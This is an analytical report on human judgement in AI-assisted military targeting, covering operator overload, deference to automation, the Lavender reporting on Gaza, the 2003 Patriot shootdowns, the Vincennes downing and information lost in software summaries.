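The last row comes from multiplying out the row above it. Total output more than doubled while the pilots' knowledge of their drones got much worse. A commander who looked only at output would have judged the larger fleet a success. One pilot found five drones comfortable, thought ten was "pushing it", and would fly fifteen only in a simulator.

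How quickly the load changes also matters. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Small changes in the number of drones from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy. After a jump of eight, accuracy was lower than in clips with the same number of drones that followed no change. After small reductions, people tended to report more workload than the new number alone would explain. The task is artificial, since software would normally report a lost drone, but the results suggest that a sudden surge of cases may do more harm than the same number reached gradually.

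### Whether people notice their own decline

The operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment overlooked drones in trouble. People can miss a problem on the screen even when they know they are overloaded.

The pilots in the study by Xu and colleagues seemed to notice when they were overloaded. Their average rating of their own awareness fell from 7.7 with five drones to 6.1 with ten and 4.8 with fifteen, while their ratings of workload rose. With a large fleet, some stopped trying to improve the flight plans, left more to the autopilot and dealt only with alerts. This is evidence against the claim that people generally fail to notice when they are overloaded, at least over seven minutes.

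People can often tell when they suddenly have too much to do, but a slow decline in their performance may be harder to detect. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) studied 48 healthy adults, most of whom were limited to four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks. Those limited to four or six hours kept getting worse at tests of attention and memory, but their own ratings of sleepiness rose only slightly after the first few days, and they were largely unaware of how impaired they had become. A staff five weeks into an air campaign is probably closer to their situation than to that of a pilot in a seven-minute test.

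### From the simulator to a staff under fire

Most of these experiments tested individuals in simulators. The participants were in no danger, could not kill anyone, and knew when the session would end. Some were students or members of the public. Trained officers should do better on familiar tasks, but in a crisis they may be frightened, short of sleep and working with damaged communications.

Officers also rarely work alone. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, argue that military decisions have become too complex for one person to understand quickly and accurately, so commanders depend heavily on their staffs. Staff members can divide up the cases and catch one another's mistakes. In a "back briefing", for example, subordinates explain to the commander how they intend to carry out a mission, so that anyone present can spot a misunderstanding before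 it affects the mission.

A fast battle may leave no time for such checks. Madison and colleagues give the example of Nasiriyah in 2003, where a rapid advance and scattered fighting caused communication between American units to break down. They blame the confusion partly on units relying on radio without face-to-face briefings. An American A-10 attack aircraft then struck a Marine unit by mistake. A staff can handle more decisions than any one of its members, but high decision density may leave too little time for the conversations that make this possible.

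For these reasons, no figure such as five drones or 31 cases an hour can serve as a limit for a real headquarters. The general pattern, that people miss more problems when they face more at once, is more likely to carry over, and fear and exhaustion should not help.

### Experts who decide quickly

The psychologist Gary Klein has spent decades studying people who make good decisions quickly. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions. The commanders rarely compared options. They usually recognised the kind of fire, thought of one action that fitted, imagined how it would go, and went ahead unless they saw a problem. Klein and colleagues later compared chess players of different strengths in normal games and in blitz, where they had only seconds per move. The weaker players blundered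 about twice as often in blitz, while the masters' blunder rate hardly rose.

Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998) describes how Michael Riley, an officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, saw a radar contact approaching from the Kuwaiti coast during the 1991 Gulf War. It looked much like the American aircraft that had been returning along the same route, but Riley felt almost at once that it was a missile. The ship shot it down, and it turned out to be an Iraqi Silkworm missile. Riley couldn't explain how he had known. Klein's team eventually concluded that the missile had appeared on the radar farther from the coast than the aircraft usually did, because it flew lower. Riley had apparently noticed this difference without being aware of what it was.

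This evidence shows that fast decisions can be good ones. It also helps explain how experts get around the limits of working memory, since they can hold a whole situation as a single chunk. But the fire commanders mostly dealt with one fire at a time and could see it, and a blitz player stays with the same board throughout. Klein's studies are about time pressure, and they are much weaker evidence that an expert can make good decisions on forty unrelated cases an hour, when each has to be taken in from the beginning.

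Daniel Kahneman, known for studying errors of intuition, worked with Klein to determine when expert intuition can be trusted. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the same signs mean the same thing each time, and people must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback on whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein added that feeling confident is not a reliable sign that an intuition is correct.

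Air defence partly meets these conditions. Physics limits how missiles and aircraft can move, crews can watch hundreds of tracks, and in an exercise they can learn within minutes what each one was. But exercises teach only the patterns their designers thought of, and an enemy has strong reason to use different ones. Nuclear crises are so rare that no one has had much practice with real ones.

Approving targets from a list may be the worst case for learning. The officer often sees no result for days, and the assessment may show only that the bomb hit the building, not that it was the right building. An officer can therefore approve thousands of targets and become faster and more confident without getting better at telling a good target from a bad one.

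## What operators do when decisions come too fast

An approver whose queue keeps growing can look at each case less carefully. The queue can also be cleared in ways that leave the approver with no real part in the decision. Hill and Gerras (2026), the US Army War College professors who wrote the War Room article about Lucy and the chocolate factory, describe how this can happen without anyone ordering it.

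In this account, demand rises first, as sensors and uncrewed weapons produce more cases to decide. Because the parts of the force depend on one another, one late decision holds up several others. A bottleneck then forms around the people who have to approve decisions, and each delay leaves the next recommendation a little more out of date. People then try to relieve the pressure. Everyone they could ask for help is just as busy, and giving up goes against military culture, so they improvise.

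Hill and Gerras explain the improvising by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. An officer may believe that every strike deserves a proper look but have no time for one. The officer can ease the discomfort by finding a quicker procedure and coming to think of it as a proper look, without intending to hand the decision over. The workaround can also increase the load. In the television episode, Lucy and Ethel hide the chocolates they can't wrap, and the supervisor, seeing none go by unwrapped, orders a faster belt. A headquarters that sees an empty queue may likewise send decisions faster.

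This is a forecast based on psychological theory and a few quotations from users of Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, rather than on measurements of staffs at work. It also assumes that people cannot slow the "decision clock", but they often can when the targets are buildings.

### Bundling, deference and changed settings

Bundling means approving many recommendations in one decision. A commander who has no time to consider thirty strikes separately might approve them as a package, knowing the area, the purpose and the total expected casualties but nothing about the individual buildings. If each entry has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, and the errors are independent, the chance that all thirty are sound is only about 21 per cent. Hill and Gerras point out that such a commander is on the loop, even if the organisation still describes the arrangement as in the loop. Seeing the strikes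 together helps the commander judge their combined effect, but not whether each building is labelled correctly.

An operator who defers to the machine opens each case but accepts its recommendation without doing the required checks. The operator then knows little about the case beyond what the machine recommended. Hill and Gerras consider this an even bigger problem than bundling.

An officer who defers to software may be acting sensibly. Suppose that the software judges 90 per cent of possible targets correctly, that an officer with twenty seconds judges 70 per cent correctly, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 340 times, and the software will be right in about 270 of those. To make the fewest mistakes, the officer should side with the software unless something about a case makes the officer unusually sure. But an officer who always defers adds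 nothing to the result. Telling this officer to trust the software less would produce more errors. Giving the officer more time, or information the software doesn't have, would help.

The third improvisation is to change the system's settings without permission. Hill and Gerras list four kinds of setting: how urgent each decision is, how long the operator has to respond, how much detail appears on the screen, and which decisions the software handles by itself. With less detail, the operator knows less about every later case. Changing what the software handles by itself can do more damage. Suppose the software approves any match it rates at 95 per cent or above and sends the rest to a person. If somebody lowers the threshold to 85 per cent to clear a backlog, the software also approves the cases in between, without anyone checking them. A commander who doesn't know about the change will believe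 people are still checking those cases. The lower threshold also stays in place for the next shift. Hill and Gerras warn that such fixes tend to become routine because they solve the immediate problem.

### Testing for removal in effect

All three improvisations can lead to removal in effect, where a person's approval makes no difference to the outcome. The obvious test is whether the approver has ever refused or changed anything. If not, automatic approval would have produced the same record.

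That record can mislead, however. If a system never makes a mistake, a careful approver and an inattentive one will both approve everything. An approver who sometimes refuses may be refusing at random, perhaps because they are tired or think a few refusals look conscientious. The following invented example has 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong.

| Approver | Wrong proposals refused | Sound proposals refused | Errors among approved strikes |
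|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Refuses at random | 5 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| Refuses for good reasons | 40 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 60 of 950 (6.3%) |

The second and third approvers both refuse 5 per cent of proposals. The second changes the outcome by preventing fifty strikes, but the remaining strikes are no more accurate than a random selection of the proposals would be. A better test is therefore whether the approver refuses wrong proposals more often than sound ones.

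A command could test whether operators catch errors by adding to the queue proposals that it knows are wrong, with a safeguard to stop anyone acting on them. This would also distinguish an operator who checks carefully and finds no errors because there are none from one who approves everything without checking. An operator who normally catches at least 14 per cent of errors would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of missing all of twenty planted ones. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real errors, which is hard to arrange when those are unknown.

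The test also applies only to one step. Analysts may prepare their proposals more carefully because they expect a person to question them, in which case even an approver who never refuses has some effect. People may also have exercised judgement earlier, when they set the system's limits. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) allow for this by defining meaningful involvement as the ability to understand, challenge or override a system's output, either at the moment of decision or through authority over its design. But they warn that as autonomy increases, people lose deliberation at the point of action. This matters because a rule written months earlier can't take account of recent changes, such as a family moving into a targeted building the day before.

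### Experiments on deference

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) tested how readily people defer to a machine on a simple military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

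Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the probability of switching was 19 per cent for those least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those with moderate familiarity, and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that novices distrust AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and well-informed people come closest to the right balance. Participants switched most often when the advice came from an extensively tested human, but they preferred an AI to a human when testing was still under way.

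A changed answer isn't always a sign of bias, since the advice was often right. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many of them had little basis for their original answers. They switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds combined a shorter time limit with more obscured pictures and always came last, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown.

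In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

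The cadets got 77 per cent correct in practice, against 52 per cent for the public, so they had more reason to trust their own judgement. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The cadets also paid attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, while the public hardly did. These results are encouraging but don't prove that military training reduces automation bias, because the cadets had chosen a military career and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public.

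Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and they conclude that distrust of the machine was far more common than bias towards it. Their own counts make this doubtful. By design, about 524 of the cadets' 1,180 easier rounds should have included AI advice, and roughly half of that advice should have contradicted the cadet's first answer. The comparison covers 516 rounds, nearly all of those with AI advice, so it seems to include many in which the AI merely confirmed a correct answer, and to count keeping that answer as rejecting the advice.

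The low switching rate among people unfamiliar with AI and the cadets' opinions are better evidence of distrust. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while the public leaned clearly the other way. Kahn and colleagues also cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's Aegis system identified the aircraft correctly and the crew rejected its output. Kania writes in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (2018) that the system was wrong and the crew trusted it too much. The two accounts can't both be right, so the case is weak evidence of either distrust or excessive trust until someone establishes what the system showed.

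Neither experiment gave participants more cases than they could handle, and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey. The experiments show that some people follow bad advice in a quick task, but they do not test Hill and Gerras's claim that a growing queue makes people defer more. They also do not test the other half of automation bias, which is failing to notice something the software has missed.

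More accurate software may not solve the problem, because users may be less likely to notice when a good system fails. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

People can also defer to a computer's recommendation when they have had time to think, even after finding a flaw in it. In a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025, a team asked Donovan, an AI planning system running on GPT-4o, for a plan. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the players took thirty minutes to realise that the plan ignored limits on resources. Even then, one of them replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

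### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In 2021 an Israeli officer writing as "Brigadier General Y.S." published a book that described a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets and proposed a machine that could generate thousands of targets during a war. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, identified the writer as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 and described a system called Lavender that was much like the one in the book. Israel had historically reserved assassinations for senior Hamas operatives it had assessed thoroughly, according to Fortune (2024). Lavender also marked low-ranking suspects, which greatly increased the number of possible targets.

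Abraham's account rests on six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, they said, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists without examining why the system had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. The source who spent about 20 seconds on each target used them mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, although the army did not necessarily strike everyone on it.

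If this account is accurate, the test for removal in effect gives a mixed result. The officer would refuse a target who turned out to be a woman, so approving every target automatically would have changed some outcomes. But the check could not reveal whether a man was a militant, which was the main thing Lavender was supposed to establish, so the human had been removed in effect from that judgement. Anyone applying the test therefore has to specify which judgement the person is supposed to make.

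Hill and Gerras use Lavender to illustrate improvisation under pressure, but the example fits their mechanism imperfectly because longer checks were feasible. Fifty analysts working twelve-hour days could have given each of the 37,000 names ten minutes and finished in just over ten days. In Abraham's account, the army permitted the shortcut. Superiors also pressed for more targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion article in +972, retells a newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000 and was told that the army didn't have that many approved targets.

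The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF's directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

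*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. Software may gather and cross-reference the data in both, in which case the dispute is about how much checking follows. The officers describe what they did, while the IDF's reply mostly states its rules, which require an independent examination but don't show how long it took.

Some specialists doubt the officers' version. Citing a Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, people did exercise judgement, but mostly when they set the threshold. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, finds more evidence of speed than of accuracy, but notes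 that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the IDF's systems. Time-stamped approval records would show how long officers spent on each target.

Newer testimony points to a different problem. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) is a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One officer recalled hundreds of cases in which he knew a family was at home, going about its normal life, and cleared the bombing anyway. By his account, he had a good deal of information, so neither ignorance nor deference to a machine explains his approvals. The IDF categorically rejects the film's allegations and says nobody can verify who the anonymous witnesses are or whether they served. In a later rebuttal, it again denied letting AI select targets (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*).

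### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Neither Patriot crew faced a long queue of cases.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in March. According to the British defence ministry's 2004 accident summary, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The ministry found that the system's criteria for such missiles were very broad and that the descending Tornado had met them. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

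In the second case, in April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre in *Army of None*, a superior ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

Kania blames the two accidents on naive trust in the system and poor preparation of its operators. Horowitz and Kahn describe a more complicated chain of human and machine failures, in which established practice favoured the automated settings. Their account seems to fit the evidence better. The crew that shot down the Tornado did make a check, and they could have been killed if they had waited and the missile had been real. But the ministry found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms, so they were poorly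 prepared to doubt the symbol in the minute they had.

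## What a computer summary leaves out

The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen in 2003 did not show how broad the criteria behind it were. Every summary saves time by leaving something out. The harm depends on what is missing and whether the person deciding can retrieve it.

### Four kinds of summary

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys the software that armed forces use and argues that objections to one type of system often don't apply to another. Objections to one type of summary often don't apply to another either. Suppose a staff knows the following about a warehouse. An image from three years ago shows military trucks outside, and an intercepted phone call from last week mentions the building. One of the two analysts on the case thinks the trucks have left for good. Nobody has checked who uses the building next door.

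| Kind of summary | What the commander might see | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | A red marker on a map | Everything except the category |
| Score | "Military storage, 0.84" | The reasons for the number, and the analysts' disagreement |
| Ranked list | Number 12 of 60 targets | How close number 12 is to number 13, and any option other than a strike |
| Generated text | "A recent intercept confirms military storage" | The age of the image, and the analyst who disagreed |

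A score can express uncertainty without showing its cause. A score of 0.5 may mean that strong evidence points both ways, or that there is hardly any evidence. The commander might ask the analysts to debate conflicting evidence, but might send a drone to collect more if there is little to go on.

Generated text is the only one of the four with room for everything. But the language model may leave out the doubts, and readers can't tell from a smooth paragraph that anything is missing. Some systems let users ask for more. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that combines data from satellites, radars and social media. According to the company, users can question its recommendations in plain English. Users could find out the old image's date this way if they had time and thought to ask.

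An empty patch on a map may mean that sensors searched the area and found nothing, or that no sensor searched it. Operators can tell which only if the software records where the sensors searched as well as what they found, and the display shows both.

### How doubt disappears on the way up

Human staffs lost information in this way long before they had computers. March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, call this "uncertainty absorption". Someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The next person treats the conclusion as a fact, combines it with others and passes on a new conclusion.

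A report can be misleading even when each step in producing it is reasonable. In an invented example, an analyst is 80 per cent sure that a building is a headquarters and reports it as one. A second officer accepts this, is 80 per cent sure that the headquarters is still in use, and reports it as active. A third is 80 per cent sure that the enemy commander works there if it is active. The final report places the enemy commander at an active headquarters, but the chance that all of this is true is only about 51 per cent.

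March and Simon's main point is that the recipient can no longer judge the conclusion, only how far to trust the sender. A commander may know that a particular intelligence officer tends to exaggerate, and can telephone the officer to ask questions. This is harder when the sender is a chain of models and databases.

Some doubt is unavoidably lost when evidence is summarised for a commander, since a commander who re-examined all of it would be doing the whole staff's work. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes how software now does much of the sorting and explaining that staffs used to do by hand. More of the doubt can therefore be lost before any human has seen it. Pfaff recommends designing systems that "make uncertainty visible".

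### What processing cannot add

Better software can't fully solve the problem, because no summary can contain more information about the world than the data behind it. Information theory has an exact statement of this limit, known as the data-processing inequality. Let W be the state of the world, D the data and S a summary that software produces from D alone. The mutual information I(W;D) measures how much knowing D reduces uncertainty about W. Then:

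I(W;S) ≤ I(W;D)

The two sides are equal if the summary keeps everything in the data that bears on the question. A summary can therefore leave out a lot without losing relevant information. For example, the colour of a truck's roof probably has no bearing on whether a warehouse is military.

The inequality describes how much information the data contain, not how much a person learns from them. An officer with one minute will usually learn more from a good paragraph than from 300 pages. A language model also draws on its training text, which counts as part of D here. That text may help the model recognise what a certain kind of truck carries, but it contains nothing about what happened at the warehouse this morning.

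A summary can lose information such as the date of an image. In a hypothetical example, a command has a list of 1,000 sites. For 200 of them, the latest imagery is old, and there is a 10 per cent chance that each site's use has changed since it was taken. The other 800 have recent imagery and a 1 per cent chance of a change.

| | Sites | Chance of changed use | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
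| Old imagery | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Recent imagery | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| Whole list | 1,000 | 2.8% | 28 |

A screen that hides the date can show only the average, 2.8 per cent, for every site. That figure is correct, but because it is the same everywhere, staff cannot use it to tell which sites are wrong. If they have time to check 200 sites and pick them at random, they can expect to catch between five and six of the 28 errors. If the screen shows the dates, they can check the 200 old entries instead and catch about 20, more than three times as many, assuming that a check always reveals a change.

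The software could also adjust for the date and show 10 per cent for some sites and 1 per cent for others. That would be just as good for choosing which sites to check. But the staff couldn't tell from the percentages that the remedy is a new photograph, and the method would work only if somebody had thought to make the score depend on the photograph's age.

### When hiding information helps

The case for summaries starts with the time it takes to read. Horvitz and Barry, who worked on displays for Space Shuttle flight controllers, accept that extra information would never make a decision worse if reading it took no time. But in an emergency, reading delays the decision. A flight engineer who sees a problem during an engine firing must decide quickly whether to stop the engine. Letting it fire may destroy the Shuttle, and stopping it too early may force the crew to ditch in the ocean.

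Horvitz and Barry propose a formal rule for what the screen should show. The computer has all the sensor readings and uses them to estimate how likely each possible fault is. It then works out which action an expert would choose after seeing only part of the readings, and evaluates that action in the light of all of them, allowing for the time the expert spends reading. In symbols, the value of a display D is:

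V(D) = Σ p(fault | all readings) × u(action chosen from D, fault, reading time for D)

The sum runs over the possible faults, and u measures how good the outcome would be. The computer should show an extra item e if V(D + e) is greater than V(D) and leave it out if V(D + e) is smaller.

Suppose an engineer who sees only the main display would stop the engine. One more reading would show that a sensor has failed, and the engineer would then let the engine run. Judged on all the evidence, stopping the engine is worth 60 points and letting it run is worth 80. The reading takes ten seconds to absorb. If each second of delay subtracts one point, showing the reading yields 70 points, so it should appear. If each second subtracts three points, showing it yields only 50, so the rule leaves it out even though the engineer will then choose the worse action. The rule also leaves out any reading that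 wouldn't change the engineer's choice, because absorbing it takes time without improving the decision.

A second version of the rule allows for non-expert users. The computer estimates how likely they are to take each possible action after seeing a given display. To build models of trainees, experienced instructors started with the expert model and removed the distinctions that trainees hadn't yet learned.

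This is a good argument against putting everything on the screen, but the rule depends on the computer having the relevant data and a sound model of what can go wrong. Conditions at NASA were favourable because readings arrived live from the Shuttle, the engineers had modelled failures of the sensors as well as of the engines, and users could open any hidden data by hand. Still, Horvitz and Barry wanted later systems to assess how incomplete their own models were. A targeting database may contain records that are years old. If the computer's model assumes that a building's use never changes, showing a record's date will have no value under the rule.

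In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article from the US Army War College's press, Matei and Reed (2025) cite research in which more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. They therefore argue that armies should want an unequal flow of information, with plentiful detail going up from the field and short, selected guidance coming back down. AI would first put the raw data in order ("condensation") and then extract what a given commander needs ("distillation"). In their example, instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander gets a one-line warning that the main supply route is compromised, with a recommended alternative.

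The single line is clearly more useful than the 40 updates to someone with a convoy on the road, but it leaves out whether the updates came from 40 observers or from one repeated report, and whether anyone has driven the alternative route lately. A link to the reports would add almost no work for the commander. Matei and Reed describe such a system, in which commanders and staff set three to five priority questions and can review the evidence behind each alert.

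The evidence that distilling information helps is thin. The article opens with a fictional scene in which a Ukrainian captain orders a successful strike from an uncluttered screen. Its only measured result comes from a simulation by students at the US Military Academy, in which AI aids cut the time from detection to firing from 11.0 minutes to 7.7, but this doesn't show that the decisions were any better.

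Matei and Reed also suggest measuring four things: how much data arrives, how quickly software processes it, how long the whole decision takes, and how much users trust the output. None of these would measure what the summary leaves out. Matei and Reed would judge trust partly by how often commanders adopt the recommendations, but a commander who approved every recommendation without reading it would get a perfect score on that measure.

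### The displays on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the data the ship's Aegis system recorded. The captain, Will Rogers, and his senior officers followed events on large flat screens that showed ships and aircraft as symbols and their movement as lines. Operators could attach labels of up to 24 characters.

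| | On the large screens | In the recorded data or in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | The label "F-14", which an operator had added | Only a civilian identification code |
| Climbing or descending | Nothing, because the screens could not show live altitude | A steady climb |
| Position in the airway | A single line for the airway | A corridor 20 nautical miles wide, with the airliner just over 3 miles from the centre |

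The F-14 label did not show that it was based on one brief and probably mistaken signal. A supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and queried its identification code. The query device covered a small area that its user had to move by hand to follow an aircraft, and the supervisor left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The device picked up a military code once, probably from an aircraft on the ground. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put the label on the screen.

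The conclusion then went further up the chain of command without the evidence for it. Rogers's superior, the admiral commanding the task force, had no usable live data from the ship. After a report of an approaching F-14, the admiral agreed that Rogers could engage it but told the ship to warn the aircraft first.

Some people disagreed, but the aircraft's label on the Vincennes stayed the same. One officer saw the aircraft rising, jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. On the nearby frigate Sides, crew members thought it was a regular flight that sailors associated with pilgrims, and the captain judged it no threat.

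In the last minute, a console operator began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The small read-outs on the consoles showed that it was climbing. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence had one directly in front of him but passed on the report without checking. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and usually left the read-outs to operators who were better trained to use them. He decided to fire between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

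Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have determined Rogers's decision, because the aircraft was low enough to attack, kept approaching and didn't answer warnings. Crowe was right that a climbing aircraft could still have been hostile, but Rogers's earlier restraint favours Crist's view. Rogers had held fire at 20 miles because the ship detected no signals from a fighter's radar, so contrary evidence could evidently still influence him.

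Fogarty and Crowe both recommended making altitude information available on the large screens. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, expected changes to the displays. The recommendation fits Horvitz and Barry's rule well, since an arrow pointing up takes a fraction of a second to read and might have changed the decision. But the arrow might not have been enough, because the adviser had the correct altitude in front of him and didn't look at it.

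Kania disagrees with Kahn and colleagues about whether Aegis misidentified the airliner, and the investigation also helps settle this question. According to Crowe, Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft. It tracked the airliner accurately, and people decided what it was. The crew trusted one another's reports over the machine's read-outs, so the case is poor evidence of automation bias and much better evidence of uncertainty absorption.

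The error persisted after the shootdown. In the first official account, Crowe described an aircraft diving outside its normal corridor, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, published when the findings came out. The ship had reported 7,800 feet and descending. Investigators traced one crew member's memory of that figure to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

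### Errors in generated summaries

The Vincennes crew could at least have checked a label against a number on the same console. Pfaff points out that operators can often check a classifier, software that sorts objects into categories, in much the same way, for example by looking at the image when it marks a tank. They can't check a language model's plan or prediction like this, because nobody knows yet whether the plan will work or the prediction will come true. Generated summaries are easier to test than plans because someone can compare them with the original reports.

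*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the research justified. Most of the models overgeneralised even when told to be accurate, three of them, including ChatGPT-4o, at rates of 26 to 73 per cent. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation as summaries by human experts.

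One change they counted was a shift from past to present tense, as when a treatment that "was effective" in a study becomes one that "is effective". The same change could matter a great deal in targeting. If a report that a building housed troops in March becomes a statement that it houses troops, the summary has removed the date and presented a past observation as a current fact.

The BBC measured invented content in early 2025 by having its journalists review four AI assistants' answers to 100 questions about the news. Nineteen per cent of the answers that cited BBC material introduced factual errors, and 13 per cent of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

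Developers have since replaced the models in both tests, so error rates may now be much lower. The tests used polished public writing. Intelligence reports are often fragmentary and contradict one another, which probably makes them harder to summarise. A system built to summarise them may do better than a general assistant.

Lost caveats are also harder for a reader to catch than invented claims. A reader who doubts a claim can check it against its source, but a missing caveat leaves nothing in the text to doubt. To find it, the reader would have to go through the original reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

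A command can estimate how often summaries leave out something serious by having analysts compare a random sample with the full reports. If they found no serious omissions in 150 summaries, the true rate would probably be below 2 per cent, which could still mean up to 20 faulty summaries in every 1,000. Armed forces seem to have published no such figures for their own systems' summaries of intelligence material.

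## What informed human judgement requires

An officer who reads a summary and signs the order has made a decision, even if the summary left out important facts. The decision is an informed judgement only if the officer also has those facts, knows how reliable they are, and has the time, competence and authority to decide otherwise. Deciding otherwise requires knowing the other options and being free to choose them.

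### When one part is missing

An experienced officer with an hour to consider a strike on a headquarters can weigh the case properly and still get it wrong if nobody has mentioned that a family moved into the top floor the day before. The officer has still exercised judgement, since nobody in a war has all the facts. A US tribunal at Nuremberg reasoned similarly about Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 to slow a Soviet pursuit that he wrongly expected. It acquitted him of that charge because the destruction had seemed necessary on the information he had.

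Not knowing how reliable the facts are does more damage, because the officer may see no reason to look further. For example, software might search a city of 10,000 buildings, 200 of them in military use, and flag 90 per cent of the military buildings and 5 per cent of the civilian ones. It would flag 180 military buildings and 490 civilian ones, so a flagged building would have only a 27 per cent chance of being military, even though the software sounds accurate. An officer can't work this out from a red marker on a map. Separate evidence about the building would help, but only if the officer realises it is needed.

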